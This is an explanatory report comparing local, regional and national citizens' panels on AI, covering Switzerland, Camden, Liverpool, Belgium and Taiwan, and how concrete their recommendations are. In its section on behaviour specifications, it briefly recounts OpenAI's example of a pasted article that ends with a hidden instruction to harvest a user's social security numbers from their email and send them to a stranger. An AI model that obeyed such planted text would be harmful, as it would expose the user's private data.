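# Does the geographic level of a deliberative panel change the rules it recommends for AI?

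## What is a deliberative panel on AI, and what does its level mean?

A deliberative panel, which scholars call a mini-public, is a group of ordinary people who together resemble a larger population. They learn about an issue, discuss it and then give a considered view. Ancient Athens let randomly drawn citizens decide public questions, and the practice has become more common again since the 2010s, with well-known cases in Ireland on same-sex marriage and abortion. Towns, governments and international bodies have since convened panels on artificial intelligence and data, and AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave.

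*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes an assembly as a "mini" version of its jurisdiction, such as the nation where it takes place. The panel's geographic level is obvious in such a case, but it is often less clear for panels on AI.

### From the lottery to the vote

Organisers begin with sortition, which means filling the seats by lottery. They usually draw twice. For example, they might write to 10,000 randomly chosen households, get 400 volunteers, and then draw 100 panel members from those 400, with quotas so that the panel matches the population on age, sex, education and similar traits. The quotas correct only for traits that the organisers measure, so the panel can still be more enthusiastic about technology, for instance, than the population is.

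Experts, interest groups and campaigners then brief the members in writing and in talks, and members question the speakers. Members hold most of their discussions in small groups, where a facilitator tries to keep confident members from crowding out quieter ones. The next step depends on the type of panel.

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations. They draft in groups, bring the drafts to the full assembly, amend them and settle the text by consensus or a vote. An assembly typically has 100 to 150 members, who meet over several weekends and spend much of that time on wording.

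A deliberative poll skips the drafting. The organisers write the proposals in advance, and participants rate them once before the discussion and again after it. A control group usually answers the same questionnaire twice without discussing anything, which lets researchers subtract whatever the news did to everybody's opinions in the meantime:

effect of deliberation = (panel after − panel before) − (control after − control before)

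If support for a proposal rises from 40% to 58% in the panel and from 41% to 45% in the control group, the estimate is 18 − 4, or 14 percentage points.

An online collective dialogue is a looser format in which participants type short statements in their own words and vote on other people's. Software groups people who vote alike and picks out statements that have support across the groups. Thousands of people can take part at low cost, but they may never talk to each other and may get little or no briefing. Such a dialogue counts as a deliberative panel only if the organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population and give participants time to learn about the issue and discuss it together.

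An ordinary survey has a sample, as a deliberative panel does, but none of the panel's other features. It records what people currently think, in the few minutes they spend answering. On many questions about AI, they may have almost no opinion to record. For example, few people have had reason to consider whose instructions a chatbot should follow when a shop's owner and a customer want different things.

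The choice of format also affects how easily two panels can be compared. Deliberative polls produce percentages on fixed items, so two polls with the same items can be compared directly, but the sponsor chose the items. Assemblies produce prose, so whoever compares two of them has to judge whether they want the same thing in different words or use the same words (usually "transparency") for different things.

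### Three meanings of level

"Level" here means local or regional, national, or transnational. The word can describe the people the organisers sampled, the body that convened the panel, or the addressee, which is the body the panel asks to act.

In an invented example, a United Nations agency pays for a panel on chatbots that give medical advice. Its staff draw sixty residents of one port town by lottery, and the residents send their recommendations to the national health ministry. The sample is local, the convener is transnational and the addressee is national, so the panel could accurately be called local, global or national.

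Suppose the residents recommend a telephone line staffed by nurses for anyone who doubts what the chatbot told them. They may want it because the town's hospital closed last year, or because the agency's briefing dwelt on access to care. Or they may have asked for it because a ministry can fund a telephone line, and would have asked a software company for something else. Each explanation involves a different meaning of "level", and we can't tell which explanation is right if we know only that a "local panel" wanted nurses.

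Even the sample can be ambiguous when a panel crosses borders. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, by the data governance campaign group Connected by Data, sets out five options for global deliberation. One is an independent global assembly, where people from many countries deliberate with each other. Another is a series of dialogues in different parts of the world, where participants may talk mostly to people from their own region, with someone combining the results afterwards. Researchers who combine results often report a pooled sample, which treats participants from several countries as one group and so averages out the differences between countries.

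Panels also differ in whom they address. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", in which a representative group would hear from the various parties and decide, on behalf of everyone affected, whether a company may collect or reuse their data and on what conditions. The company would have to wait for the assembly's permission rather than just receive its advice. The proposal is a design exercise and has not yet been tested.

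### What a behaviour specification is

A panel that addresses an AI company may hope to change the company's behaviour specification, a written document that sets out how a model should respond and which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model, Claude, are two examples.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. OpenAI can vary "system" rules, for example by a user's age. The next two levels are the instructions of developers, who build products on the model, and then those of users. The lowest level is "guidelines", which even an implied request can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, lifts the guideline against swearing. Much of the document consists of defaults,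 which apply when neither the user nor the company deploying the model has asked for something else.

One short rule in that edition covers instructions that seem mistaken, don't fit what the user wants, or come from a doubtful source. The assistant should lean towards "asking the user for confirmation or clarification before taking any potentially costly actions". In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary for colleagues. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and ask the user about that instruction before acting on it.

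OpenAI has since revised the document. The new version, announced on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the guidance under five values, which cover doing what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, respecting people's agency, and showing care. OpenAI also updated the chain of command and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the two philosophically and practically similar.

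Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on its vision for Claude and names Claude as the primary reader, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for humans. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues point out that the constitution, published in January 2026, runs to 84 pages and that much of it explains why Anthropic wants Claude to hold certain values. A panel that wanted to amend it would have to supply reasons as well as rules.

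These documents differ from law in ways that matter more here than the similarities, although OpenAI compares them to constitutions and case law. A legislature passes a law, courts interpret it, and people who break it face penalties, whereas a company writes its own specification and can rewrite it at will. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, before the October 2026 one. The company credits some of the September 2025 changes to public input. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually aims the text zero to three months ahead of what its models already do. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the text, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the text, whereas legislatures rarely change a law to permit what an offender did.

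A policy recommendation is different because the panel is asking an institution to act, for example by funding an inspectorate, banning a use of AI or publishing a register. A model can't do these things in a conversation. OpenAI makes the same distinction when it explains that the Model Spec describes the model rather than the whole product, and that usage policies, monitoring and enforcement are separate. A good recommendation may therefore not belong in a specification, because the panel addressed it to an institution rather than to the model.

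The authority levels also limit what a local panel could achieve. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI committed that localization of its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, would never override anything above a guideline, except where the law requires it. Under that commitment, a town's or a country's panel could get a local variation in tone or style fairly easily, but anything more significant would require either a law or a change to the rule for everybody.

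### How concrete is a recommendation?

Panels vary widely in how much their recommendations leave for others to fill in. In the comparisons that follow, a recommendation gets one point for each of five things it states: who acts, when, what they do, what the exceptions are, and how someone could check compliance. This score was devised for this report, and nobody has validated it.

These two invented recommendations differ in precision. The vague one is "AI should treat people with dignity." The precise one is "When a resident disputes a benefits decision, the council's chatbot must offer to pass the conversation to a member of staff, unless the office is closed, and the council must check fifty such conversations a month."

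| Element | Vague recommendation | Precise recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Unclear: the model, its maker or its owner (0) | The council's chatbot (1) |
| When | Not stated (0) | When a resident disputes a benefits decision (1) |
| What they do | No particular act (0) | Offers to pass the conversation to staff (1) |
| Exceptions | Not stated (0) | When the office is closed (1) |
| How to check | Not stated (0) | The council checks fifty conversations a month (1) |
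| Total | 0 | 5 |

OpenAI's rule about costly actions would score three out of five. It names the assistant, the situations and the act, but no exceptions and no check. Stating that there are no exceptions would earn a fourth point, and OpenAI does this in the same edition for its rule that an assistant must stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user. OpenAI handles checking outside the rule, with a set of test scenarios it published in March 2026 to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. A panel's recommendation that scores three therefore does as well on this scale as a working rule in a real specification.

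The closest published standard in OpenAI's account is for model rules, not assembly recommendations. It says a reader should be able to take a realistic request and write an answer that a second reader would recognise as clearly within or outside the rules. "Be honest" falls short of this; OpenAI calls it a good value but an incomplete decision procedure. The two-reader test is harder to pass than the five-point count, because the phrase "potentially costly" earns a point in the count even if two readers would disagree about whether it covers a £30 train ticket. Worked examples are supposed to settle such cases, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the October 2026 text have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

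Neither test measures whether a rule is good. A cruel rule can score five, and a rule that scores low, such as "treat people with dignity", may be the wisest one a panel writes.

### What would count as an effect of level

To show that level changed a recommendation, a study would need panels with the same question, sponsor, length and method but different levels. For example, a sponsor could ask several panels when, if ever, a chatbot should tell a parent what a teenager has written to it. Each panel would have eighty members, meet for two weekends, receive the same briefing and address its recommendations to the same AI company. Some panels would draw their members from a single town, some from a whole country and some from several countries. If the town panels then wrote different rules from the national ones, or more concrete ones, level would be a fair explanation.

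Comparing geographic levels requires more than one panel at each level. A single town may be unusually rich or old, or home to a large technology employer, and its panel's recommendations may reflect that. Chance matters too, since two panels from the same population would be unlikely to write the same text. The difference between levels therefore has to be large relative to the variation within each level. If five town panels scored 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 for concreteness, a single national panel's score of 4 would show very little about the effect of level, because two of the town panels scored the same.

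The experiment also has to vary level in only one sense at a time. The imagined sponsor varies who sits on the panels and keeps the same convener and addressee. Sending the recommendations of half the town panels to the council, and telling those panels' members so at the start, would be a separate experiment and might well produce a different result.

Real panels rarely differ only in level. *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation with and beyond AI* separates "scaling up", to higher levels of government, from having more participants, more processes, more impact or better deliberation. A panel that moves up a level often changes in several of these respects at once. Some of these changes may be impossible to separate from level. People who share no language need interpreters, which slows discussion, so a transnational panel can seldom follow quite the same method as a town's.

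Studies that use one questionnaire in several countries have the advantage of keeping the questions the same, but they compare only national samples. If Germans and Brazilians answer differently, that can show that the country matters, but not whether a town, a nation and a group of nations would write different rules.

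## What have local and regional panels recommended?

Panels of residents have deliberated on AI or data in the London borough of Camden, the Liverpool City Region and French-speaking Switzerland. They addressed nearly all their requests to public bodies. In Camden and Liverpool, the bodies that convened the panels could carry out much of what the panels asked for. The Swiss conveners were universities, which could only pass the proposals on.

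### A regional panel that asked for federal action

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met over two weekends for an assembly on AI at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The organisers, EPFL's AI Center and the University of Geneva, selected them by weighted lottery from a pool of volunteers. The members chose which AI issues to address. They had eight clusters of issues after the first weekend and cut them to five on the third day. On the fourth day they wrote their proposals while staff edited the text in front of them on a large screen. For each issue they could make two proposals to "society" and two to "policymakers".

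The cover of the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the number of proposals as 20, but the list inside has only 19 because the fifth issue has a single proposal for society. The French text that the members approved has the same 19, so the difference isn't a translation error.

The author scored those 19 proposals for concreteness in the table, and no second reader has checked the scores. A proposal gets the point for "who" only if its wording names somebody who must act, pay or check, so being listed under the column heading "for policymakers" is not enough. It gets the point for "what" if a reader could tell whether the proposed action had happened.

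| Issue | Made to | Proposal, shortened | Parts stated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the state | Society | Politicians, experts and citizens guide and assess how AI strategies are carried out | Who, what, check | 3 |
| | Society | Strengthen AI research through calls for proposals, competitions and conferences | What | 1 |
| | Policymakers | Create a federal office for AI to define and carry out a strategy | Who, what | 2 |
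| | Policymakers | Give AI research and development lasting funding | What | 1 |
| Access and education | Society | Support associations, media and schools in informing the public and handling dependency | Who, what | 2 |
| | Society | Hold local events about AI that favour human contact | What | 1 |
| | Policymakers | Create pools of experts to help train and warn the population | Who, what | 2 |
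| | Policymakers | Increase funding for social, cultural, sporting and artistic activities | What | 1 |
| Work | Society | Adopt protective measures and adapt training | None | 0 |
| | Society | Umbrella bodies and unions set aside funds for retraining after job losses due to AI | Who, when, what | 3 |
| | Policymakers | Tax providers that cause lasting job losses through AI | Who, when, what | 3 |
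| | Policymakers | Rethink career transitions, for example by adapting unemployment insurance | What | 1 |
| Origin of works | Society | Create a label for human work, with a tamper-proof digital signature | What, check | 2 |
| | Society | Let authors refuse the use and modification of their work by AI | When, what | 2 |
| | Policymakers | Federal recognition and support for the label | Who, what | 2 |
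| | Policymakers | Adapt and strengthen copyright | What | 1 |
| Responsible practice | Society | Provide courses on data protection and scams for all ages | What | 1 |
| | Policymakers | Pass legislation and set up an independent body to audit ethical compliance | Who, what, check | 3 |
| | Policymakers | Create a federal task force of government, police and experts against cybercrime | Who, what | 2 |

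The proposals average 1.7 out of five, and none scores above three. Eighteen of the 19 specify what should happen, but only nine specify who should do it. Three specify when, three include some way of checking, and none includes an exception. Another scorer could reasonably change several scores by a point. For instance, the copyright proposal gets credit for "what" although it doesn't specify what the stronger protection would be. But another scorer seems very unlikely to find any exceptions.

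None of the 19 proposals concerns how a model should respond to a user. Ten are for policymakers and nine are for society, though some of the nine would also need public bodies. The courses, for example, would run partly in schools. The proposal closest to a rule for a model is authors' right to refuse. A company could partly respect this right by having its model decline to rework a text whose author has objected, but much of the duty would fall on whoever collects the model's training data.

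Before the assembly, the organisers surveyed 734 people in the region, and 90% agreed that an AI system should always tell people plainly when they are dealing with a machine. This rule for a model's behaviour would score four because it states who must do what and when, and "always" rules out exceptions. The organisers wrote that survey item, and it was more concrete than anything the assembly produced in four days. To help people tell human work from machine output, the members chose to label the human work.

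Members may have written nothing for models because the format gave them a column for society and one for policymakers, but none for AI companies. They may also have thought it pointless to ask companies for anything, since 10% of respondents in the survey had high trust in technology companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities. The EPFL AI Center's web summary, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, lists "meaningful human control" among the proposals' central themes, but that idea comes from the preamble, and no numbered proposal provides for it.

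The regional panel asked mainly for federal action. Its first objective was a national AI strategy. Three of the ten proposals for policymakers (the AI office, the recognition of the label and the cybercrime task force) name a federal institution, and copyright and unemployment insurance are also matters of federal law. Cantons, Switzerland's states, appear only twice, once as recipients of expert help and once as a possible level for the retraining funds.

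The panel's members came from one region and proposed national rules, but this doesn't show that people in regions want them. French-speaking Switzerland is a language area without a government of its own, so the members had no regional authority to address, and the national government was the obvious alternative. Two members of the federal parliament also spoke to them on the first day about digital sovereignty and regulation. In the survey, the most common answer to who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI was the Swiss government, at 31%.

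### Panels whose convener could act

In 2021, Camden Council asked residents to draft its rules on data. Nineteen of them met on three Saturdays that autumn to discuss how the council used data and agree on what a Data Charter should contain, according to *Developing a Data Charter with Residents* by Involve, the public participation charity that led the sessions. The council had recruited the group to match the 2011 census, according to its own *Developing the Data Charter*, and the members also had the results of 42 interviews with other residents. They wrote seven principles. One of them, "Build trust through transparency", scores zero because it doesn't specify who should do what.

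The council's cabinet adopted the charter in January 2022 and responded with its own commitments, set out in Camden Council's *Camden publishes Data Charter promising safer and ethical use of data*. It said it would publish all its data-sharing agreements in a register, except where it had to protect other people's personal data or commercial secrets. That commitment scores three because it specifies the actor, the act and the exceptions. None of the Swiss proposals includes exceptions. However, the residents had supplied the principle behind Camden's commitment, and the detail came from the council, which would have to carry it out.

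A second panel discussed specific projects, but its main addition to the charter was also a general principle, that information about data use should be clear and accessible. In January 2023 the council brought in about 20 new residents for three days to test the charter on four real projects. An observer from LOTI, which works with London's councils on technology, attended one of those days and described it in *How ordinary residents are creating Camden Council's Data Charter* (2023). The residents spotted a possible flaw in the way one research project collected its data. When they discussed a project that monitored air quality inside private homes, they asked whether the council had allowed for new low-emission zones. They also wanted to see how well automated processes performed against human ones. People who live in the borough are well placed to raise some of these points.

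The council again responded in more detail than the panel had asked for. It promised easy-read, sign-language and translated materials by August 2023. In 2022 it had also promised a panel every year, but it decided to replace resident panels with "Camden Talks", less formal events in five neighbourhoods.

Camden Council has published two versions of its commitment to involve residents when it adopts new technology. Its *Camden updates Data Charter promising ethical use of and accessible communications about data* (2023) commits the council to communicate with residents, through a panel or the Talks, if the technology significantly alters frontline services. Its *Our commitments to the Data Charter* promises a panel before the council decides to implement any technology or use of data that is new to it. The second version is stricter and easier to check. The council's *Camden's Generative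 AI Pilot Programme* reports that staff are now testing tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. The stricter promise appears to cover those tools, so a resident could ask the council for the date of the panel.

Liverpool's assembly was larger and dealt with AI directly. The regional NHS, the Liverpool City Region Combined Authority (which spans six council areas) and a research centre at the University of Liverpool convened it, and the Combined Authority paid for it. Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025) independently evaluated the process in *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*. The organisers wrote to 21,000 households and chose 59 residents from those who replied. Over four days in March 2025, the residents considered what "trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation" would look like in the city region, and how residents, policymakers and experts should work together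 to bring it about.

The members drafted about 80 principles. On the last day, the chair grouped them by theme over lunch and cut them to 22, which the members then ranked. Some members did not understand how the list had shrunk so much, and one table was frustrated at losing principles it had carefully worded to work together. After further editing and an online session with members, 11 principles remained.

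Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025) explains each of its principles, which vary widely in precision. The first is to use data and AI "for the good and benefit of the community", which could justify almost any project. The third is much more practical. It requires each project to name who is responsible for dealing with bias, for updating and monitoring its algorithms and for training front-line staff, and to tell service users whom to contact to challenge an algorithm's decision. The eighth requires a public register of projects and their outcomes, with a flag on those that use AI. The eleventh requires a review at least every two years, which must be independent of the signatories and involve residents. It scores four because it specifies who, when and what, and the review is also a way to check the other ten principles.

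All three conveners signed letters of support. According to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter*, the signatories committed to using the charter when they approve and set up large data and AI projects, and the Combined Authority said it would start by building the principles into a framework for how the region's public services handle information. The Civic Data Cooperative, the university-hosted team that ran the assembly, then turned the principles into a form for project staff.

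That step preserved some requirements better than others. Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals* (2025) makes reporting to the public register mandatory, as the residents wanted. The charter's explanation of privacy also says residents should always be able to refuse to have their data shared or AI used on them, but the form turns this into a question about whether people have any option to refuse. A project team could answer "no" and still complete the form correctly.

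The charter's weak point is enforcement. Beckett and Fryer-Smith note that no single organisation owns it, so the signatories have to hold each other to account, and they saw early signs that some might adopt only the parts they liked. One of the 31 members who answered the final survey thought the charter unenforceable because it had no tangible targets. Projects can lose the charter's stamp if they fail to report their risks, but the original signatories would oversee this themselves. The Cooperative's funding ends in 2026, though the University of Liverpool says in *Civic Data Cooperative (CDC)* that other programmes will carry the charter on. So far the signatories have mostly adopted it on paper. A project that one of them redesigned or dropped because of the charter would be stronger evidence that it works.

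The evaluators could not tell from the table discussions whether members considered the city region an important unit. In later interviews, members generally found the regional focus helpful, and one was glad that somebody was investing time in the north of England. Others said that charters from elsewhere in the world raised similar concerns. That similarity is weak evidence that geographic level makes no difference, because the organisers had shown members some of those charters before they finished drafting their own. A few members worried that they had relied on the examples too much, but the evaluators concluded that the examples had not influenced them unduly.

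### Events without a drawn panel

In July 2025, the government of Washington, DC held a public listening session on AI using DELiberationIO, an online platform from researchers at Stanford and MIT. The software asks each participant about the topic, shows how other people's opinions are distributed and generates follow-up questions. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes the session as a town hall meeting and reports one main conclusion from the city's technology office, that people want AI to make dealing with government easier. This is an attitude rather than a recommendation, because it doesn't specify which services the city should change or what an AI system should do when it gets something wrong.

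The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange of March 2026 produced far more detail in a single day. Its 99 participants came mainly from government, the NHS, finance, universities and civic groups, with some from the wider public. The organisers called it a "stakeholder assembly", and it was not a deliberative panel in the sense used here, because the participants were not chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They worked at 13 tables, and the university then wrote 16 recommendations, which Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes as "shaped by" the discussions, not as a verbatim record of them.

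Several of these proposals are more precise than most of the Swiss ones. One would require any new commercial data centre in Scotland to set up a community benefit trust, as wind and solar farms already do. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes another, which would let private companies use NHS Scotland data only if they met a legal test of public benefit. Participants who worked in the health service or in government presumably knew which legal and financial tools existed, whereas the Swiss members had two weekends to learn about them.

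The Edinburgh recommendations also went to the Scottish and UK governments, although the event took place in one city. Some of the recommendations would benefit the university that hosted it. The university asked for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which it houses, and for a standing citizens' assembly on AI with itself as institutional partner. In Switzerland, the members' proposal for lasting research funding likewise names EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. The requests are not unreasonable, but the hosts may have influenced them as much as the locations did.

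### What the local panels were specific about

Camden and Liverpool residents were most precise about information: who holds data, who is responsible for an algorithm, where the public can read about a project and who reviews it later. On these points, the best parts of the Liverpool charter are more concrete than anything from the Swiss assembly. But the typical principle is no more concrete than the Swiss recommendations, and some are vaguer. "Build trust through transparency" is easier to agree with and harder to violate than a rule that taxes companies whose AI destroys jobs.

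A charter also leads residents to use general wording, because it has to cover every project. Stakeholders in Liverpool wanted text that would stay useful in future and not be tied to particular projects, and the organisers planned the sessions accordingly. Camden's residents could be very specific about an air-quality study, but that detail did not fit in a list of principles for the whole council. Either panel might have written more specific text if it had been deciding on a single service.

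Neither city's panel wrote a procurement rule. Camden's residents wanted the council's external partners to sign up to the charter, and the council promised to encourage them to do so. A procurement rule would have made signing a condition of getting a contract. The Liverpool guide mentions procurement once, as one of the stages when staff should think about good practice.

Neither panel wrote rules for how a model should answer. Camden's first panel met a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and discussed the council's data. Liverpool's met when chatbots were common, but Beckett and Fryer-Smith observed that members discussed AI in general terms and did not distinguish systems that find patterns from those that generate text. A council chatbot could still meet two of the Liverpool requirements by telling residents that they are talking to an AI and whom to contact about a decision. A council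 could put both requirements in its own instructions to the model without the AI company changing its specification. No convener asked these panels how a model should behave, so the lack of such rules can't be attributed to the panels' geographic level.

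## What have national panels recommended?

Between them, national panels in Belgium, Taiwan and England asked for many of the same things as the Swiss assembly, including retraining for workers and labels that show whether a person or a machine made something. The panels differed more in what happened after they met. Taiwan's legislature passed a law against online fraud less than four months after a panel there discussed AI and online information. The European Union had already negotiated its AI Act when the Belgian panel reported to it, and no government had promised the English panel an answer.

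### Belgium: a national sample with a European question

In January 2024, the Belgian foreign ministry's organising team wrote to 16,200 randomly chosen people, and 1,170 volunteered. The team drew 60 members from these volunteers, with quotas for language, region, age, sex and social background, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Twenty-three of the 60 were aged 16 to 24, because the organisers wanted extra seats for people about to vote in their first European election. The members met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April.

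Belgium then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate European laws. The organisers therefore asked how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European players should focus on over the next five years. The panel had a national sample and a national convener, but its recommendations were mainly for a European audience. Accordingly, two of the members' nine key messages concern the EU's place in the world and its role in global agreements, and the members called their work a gift to the other 26 member states. The panel therefore provides little evidence of what Belgians would have asked of their own government.

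The organisers also suggested that members write a vision rather than recommendations, since technical advice might soon be out of date. Each of the nine messages has a short statement and a longer explanation, and six also have "avenues to explore", about 30 further ideas in all. The author assigned the scores in the table without a second reader. Each message gets the score of the most concrete request in its short statement. The right-hand columns show the most concrete avenue, where there is one.

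| Key message | Parts stated | Score | Most concrete avenue, shortened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Who | 1 | None | – |
| Learning to deal with AI | None | 0 | Always pay authors when people use AI to create new works (when, what, exceptions) | 3 |
| Economy and power | Who, when | 2 | Tax only the profits that come from using AI (when, what) | 2 |
| Research and innovation | What | 1 | None | – |
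| Environment | None | 0 | Assess any use of AI against set criteria and fine suppliers that fail (who, when, what, check) | 4 |
| Deepfakes and unreliable information | Who, what | 2 | Media and political parties disclose when they have used AI, or face sanctions (who, when, what) | 3 |
| The EU's position in the world | Who, what | 2 | Europe forces companies to withdraw systems that break its rules (who, when, what) | 3 |
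| Global agreements | Who, what | 2 | Europe starts agreements with willing countries and lets others join later (who, what) | 2 |
| Human involvement in decisions | When, what | 2 | None | – |

The key messages average 1.3 out of five, compared with 1.7 for the Swiss proposals. The gap is too small to mean much, particularly because the Belgian organisers had discouraged recommendations. None of the nine statements includes exceptions or a way to check compliance.

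Some of the avenues are much more precise, though picking the best one for each message makes the panel look more precise than it was. The environmental proposal scores four, but the members never settled the criteria, so whoever wrote the regulation would still have to make the main decision. The members also thought the environmental harm from AI was acceptable when AI saves lives, which sounds like an exception, but they left it out of the proposal.

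In one passage, explaining human involvement in medicine, the members came close to writing a rule for a model. They accepted AI as a source of information but said it must not prescribe medication on its own. A company could put that in a behaviour specification with little change, but the members presumably had hospitals and regulators in mind, since nobody had asked them to write rules for a chatbot.

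Petit and Oleart argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the organisers steered the panel towards policies the EU had already chosen. Petit and Oleart attended all three weekends but could follow only the French-speaking working groups. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, and the two observers noted that trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. A moderator cut off a member who raised Israel's use of AI in war. The organisers also changed the line-up of experts for the last weekend because they thought the members had become too critical of AI.

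The change of experts is the most serious of these complaints. Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 out of five at the start of the panel to 3.8 at the end, and the organisers took this as evidence that such panels transform people's attitudes. Without a control group or the original experts, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from learning rather than from the choice of experts.

The criticism fits the text less well. Petit and Oleart describe the economic proposals as mostly about private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships, but the proposals also include a tax on AI profits, a universal basic income and strong objections to monopolies. The members also wanted the EU to classify deepfakes as high risk, which the AI Act generally did not do. In its press release *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the Belgian Presidency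 of the Council of the EU, which organised the panel, acknowledged a gap between citizens' concerns and the Act.

The members presented their messages on 25 May 2024 to members of the European Parliament, company representatives and a Belgian minister. Davies, in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, reports that few journalists attended and that members and the audience asked how the work would have any influence. Belgium's FPS Foreign Affairs, the ministry in charge, hoped the work would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029 and inform Belgium's own positions. EU leaders adopted that agenda a month later. The EU institutions had reached their deal on the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so the request about deepfakes came too late to affect the negotiations. None of these accounts mentions a decision that the messages changed.

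### Taiwan: what the panel was asked

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs began holding "alignment assemblies" in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an international non-governmental organisation. In the first round, 403 people used Polis, an online discussion tool, to vote on each other's statements about generative AI. Workshops in Taipei and Tainan then covered six themes. Most participants had a professional background in technology, according to Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*, so this was not a deliberative panel in the sense used here. Their broad conclusions were that workers would need training, some industries would need help, and companies needed clear rules.

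The assembly of 23 March 2024 was a deliberative poll, despite its name. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. On the afternoon of the assembly, 447 people met online in 44 small groups, 12 of which consisted of people who work in the digital sector. Of these participants, 436 stayed throughout and completed the questionnaires before and after.

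The organisers selected and weighted the participants by age, sex and region, and Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has described them as statistically the same as the wider population. But according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' own account, *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, 88% had at least a college degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The panel had few people who rarely go online, and they may well be more exposed to some kinds of fraud.

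The organisers asked the groups four questions. The first was whether large platforms should regulate themselves more or the government should supervise them more. The other three were about how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to "information integrity", help users maintain it and raise standards for it. The term covers how far people can trust what they see online. None of the questions mentions fraud or advertising.

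Participants then rated 17 proposals from 0 to 10. Support for most fell after the discussion but stayed above 80%. It fell furthest for making platforms disclose their algorithms, from 83% to 56%. Some results are hard to interpret. On the first question, 85% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86% that the government should, so at least 71% agreed with both.

Two proposals concerned how a model should answer. Ninety per cent of participants wanted the platforms' generative AI to draw on diverse sources when it provides information, and 84% wanted it to rely mainly on internationally accredited ones. The first scores three for concreteness because it states who, when and what. The organisers wrote both proposals, but the participants did consider how a model should answer, which no convener had asked the residents in Camden or Liverpool to do.

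The ministry could also put pressure on companies by testing their models, without changing any company's specification. It had opened a centre for testing AI products in December 2023, and 88% of participants wanted the centre to test language models for information integrity. At a meeting on 17 April, large international companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their models, though this does not mean they would submit them or change a model that failed.

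### From the Taiwanese panel to the law

Tang has since said that the assembly led directly to a law. In this account, the ministry convened the assembly because of deepfake scam advertisements. Participants supplied three ideas that passed a final vote. More than 85% were happy with the package, and the rest could live with it. Tang says the advertisements were under legal control "only two months after".

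Records from 2024 support a looser connection. Four days after the event, Tang described its topic as information integrity (SayIt, *Conversation with Stanford graduate students*, 2024). The example was paid political messages on signboards outside railway stations during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, not a scam. The ministry's report gives separate results for each proposal and no vote on a package, and its scale counts everyone who did not agree as neutral or opposed. Chung's *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (2024) reports that the legislature passed the anti-fraud act on 12 July, nearly four months after the assembly.

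The government was already under pressure to act. The cabinet had started a national anti-fraud programme in July 2022, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *過勞的天平!正義如何伸張* (2023). Legislators complained that a later version of the programme mentioned the digital ministry only ten times and the interior ministry 127 times, and they demanded quarterly progress reports. One of those reports, the digital ministry's *針對堵詐、阻詐成效（第一季）書面報告* (2024), opens with this complaint.

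The 24-hour deadline for removing scam advertisements predates the assembly. In October 2023, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that platforms already had 24 hours to remove suspected fake investment advertisements after a police notice, with a fine of NT$120,000 for each breach. *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024) describes later rules, under which large platforms must take down a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice or face a fine of up to NT$25 million (about US$780,000). The assembly's participants supported "substantial" fines for platforms that damage information integrity through misuse of AI, but they did not rate a deadline or a specific amount.

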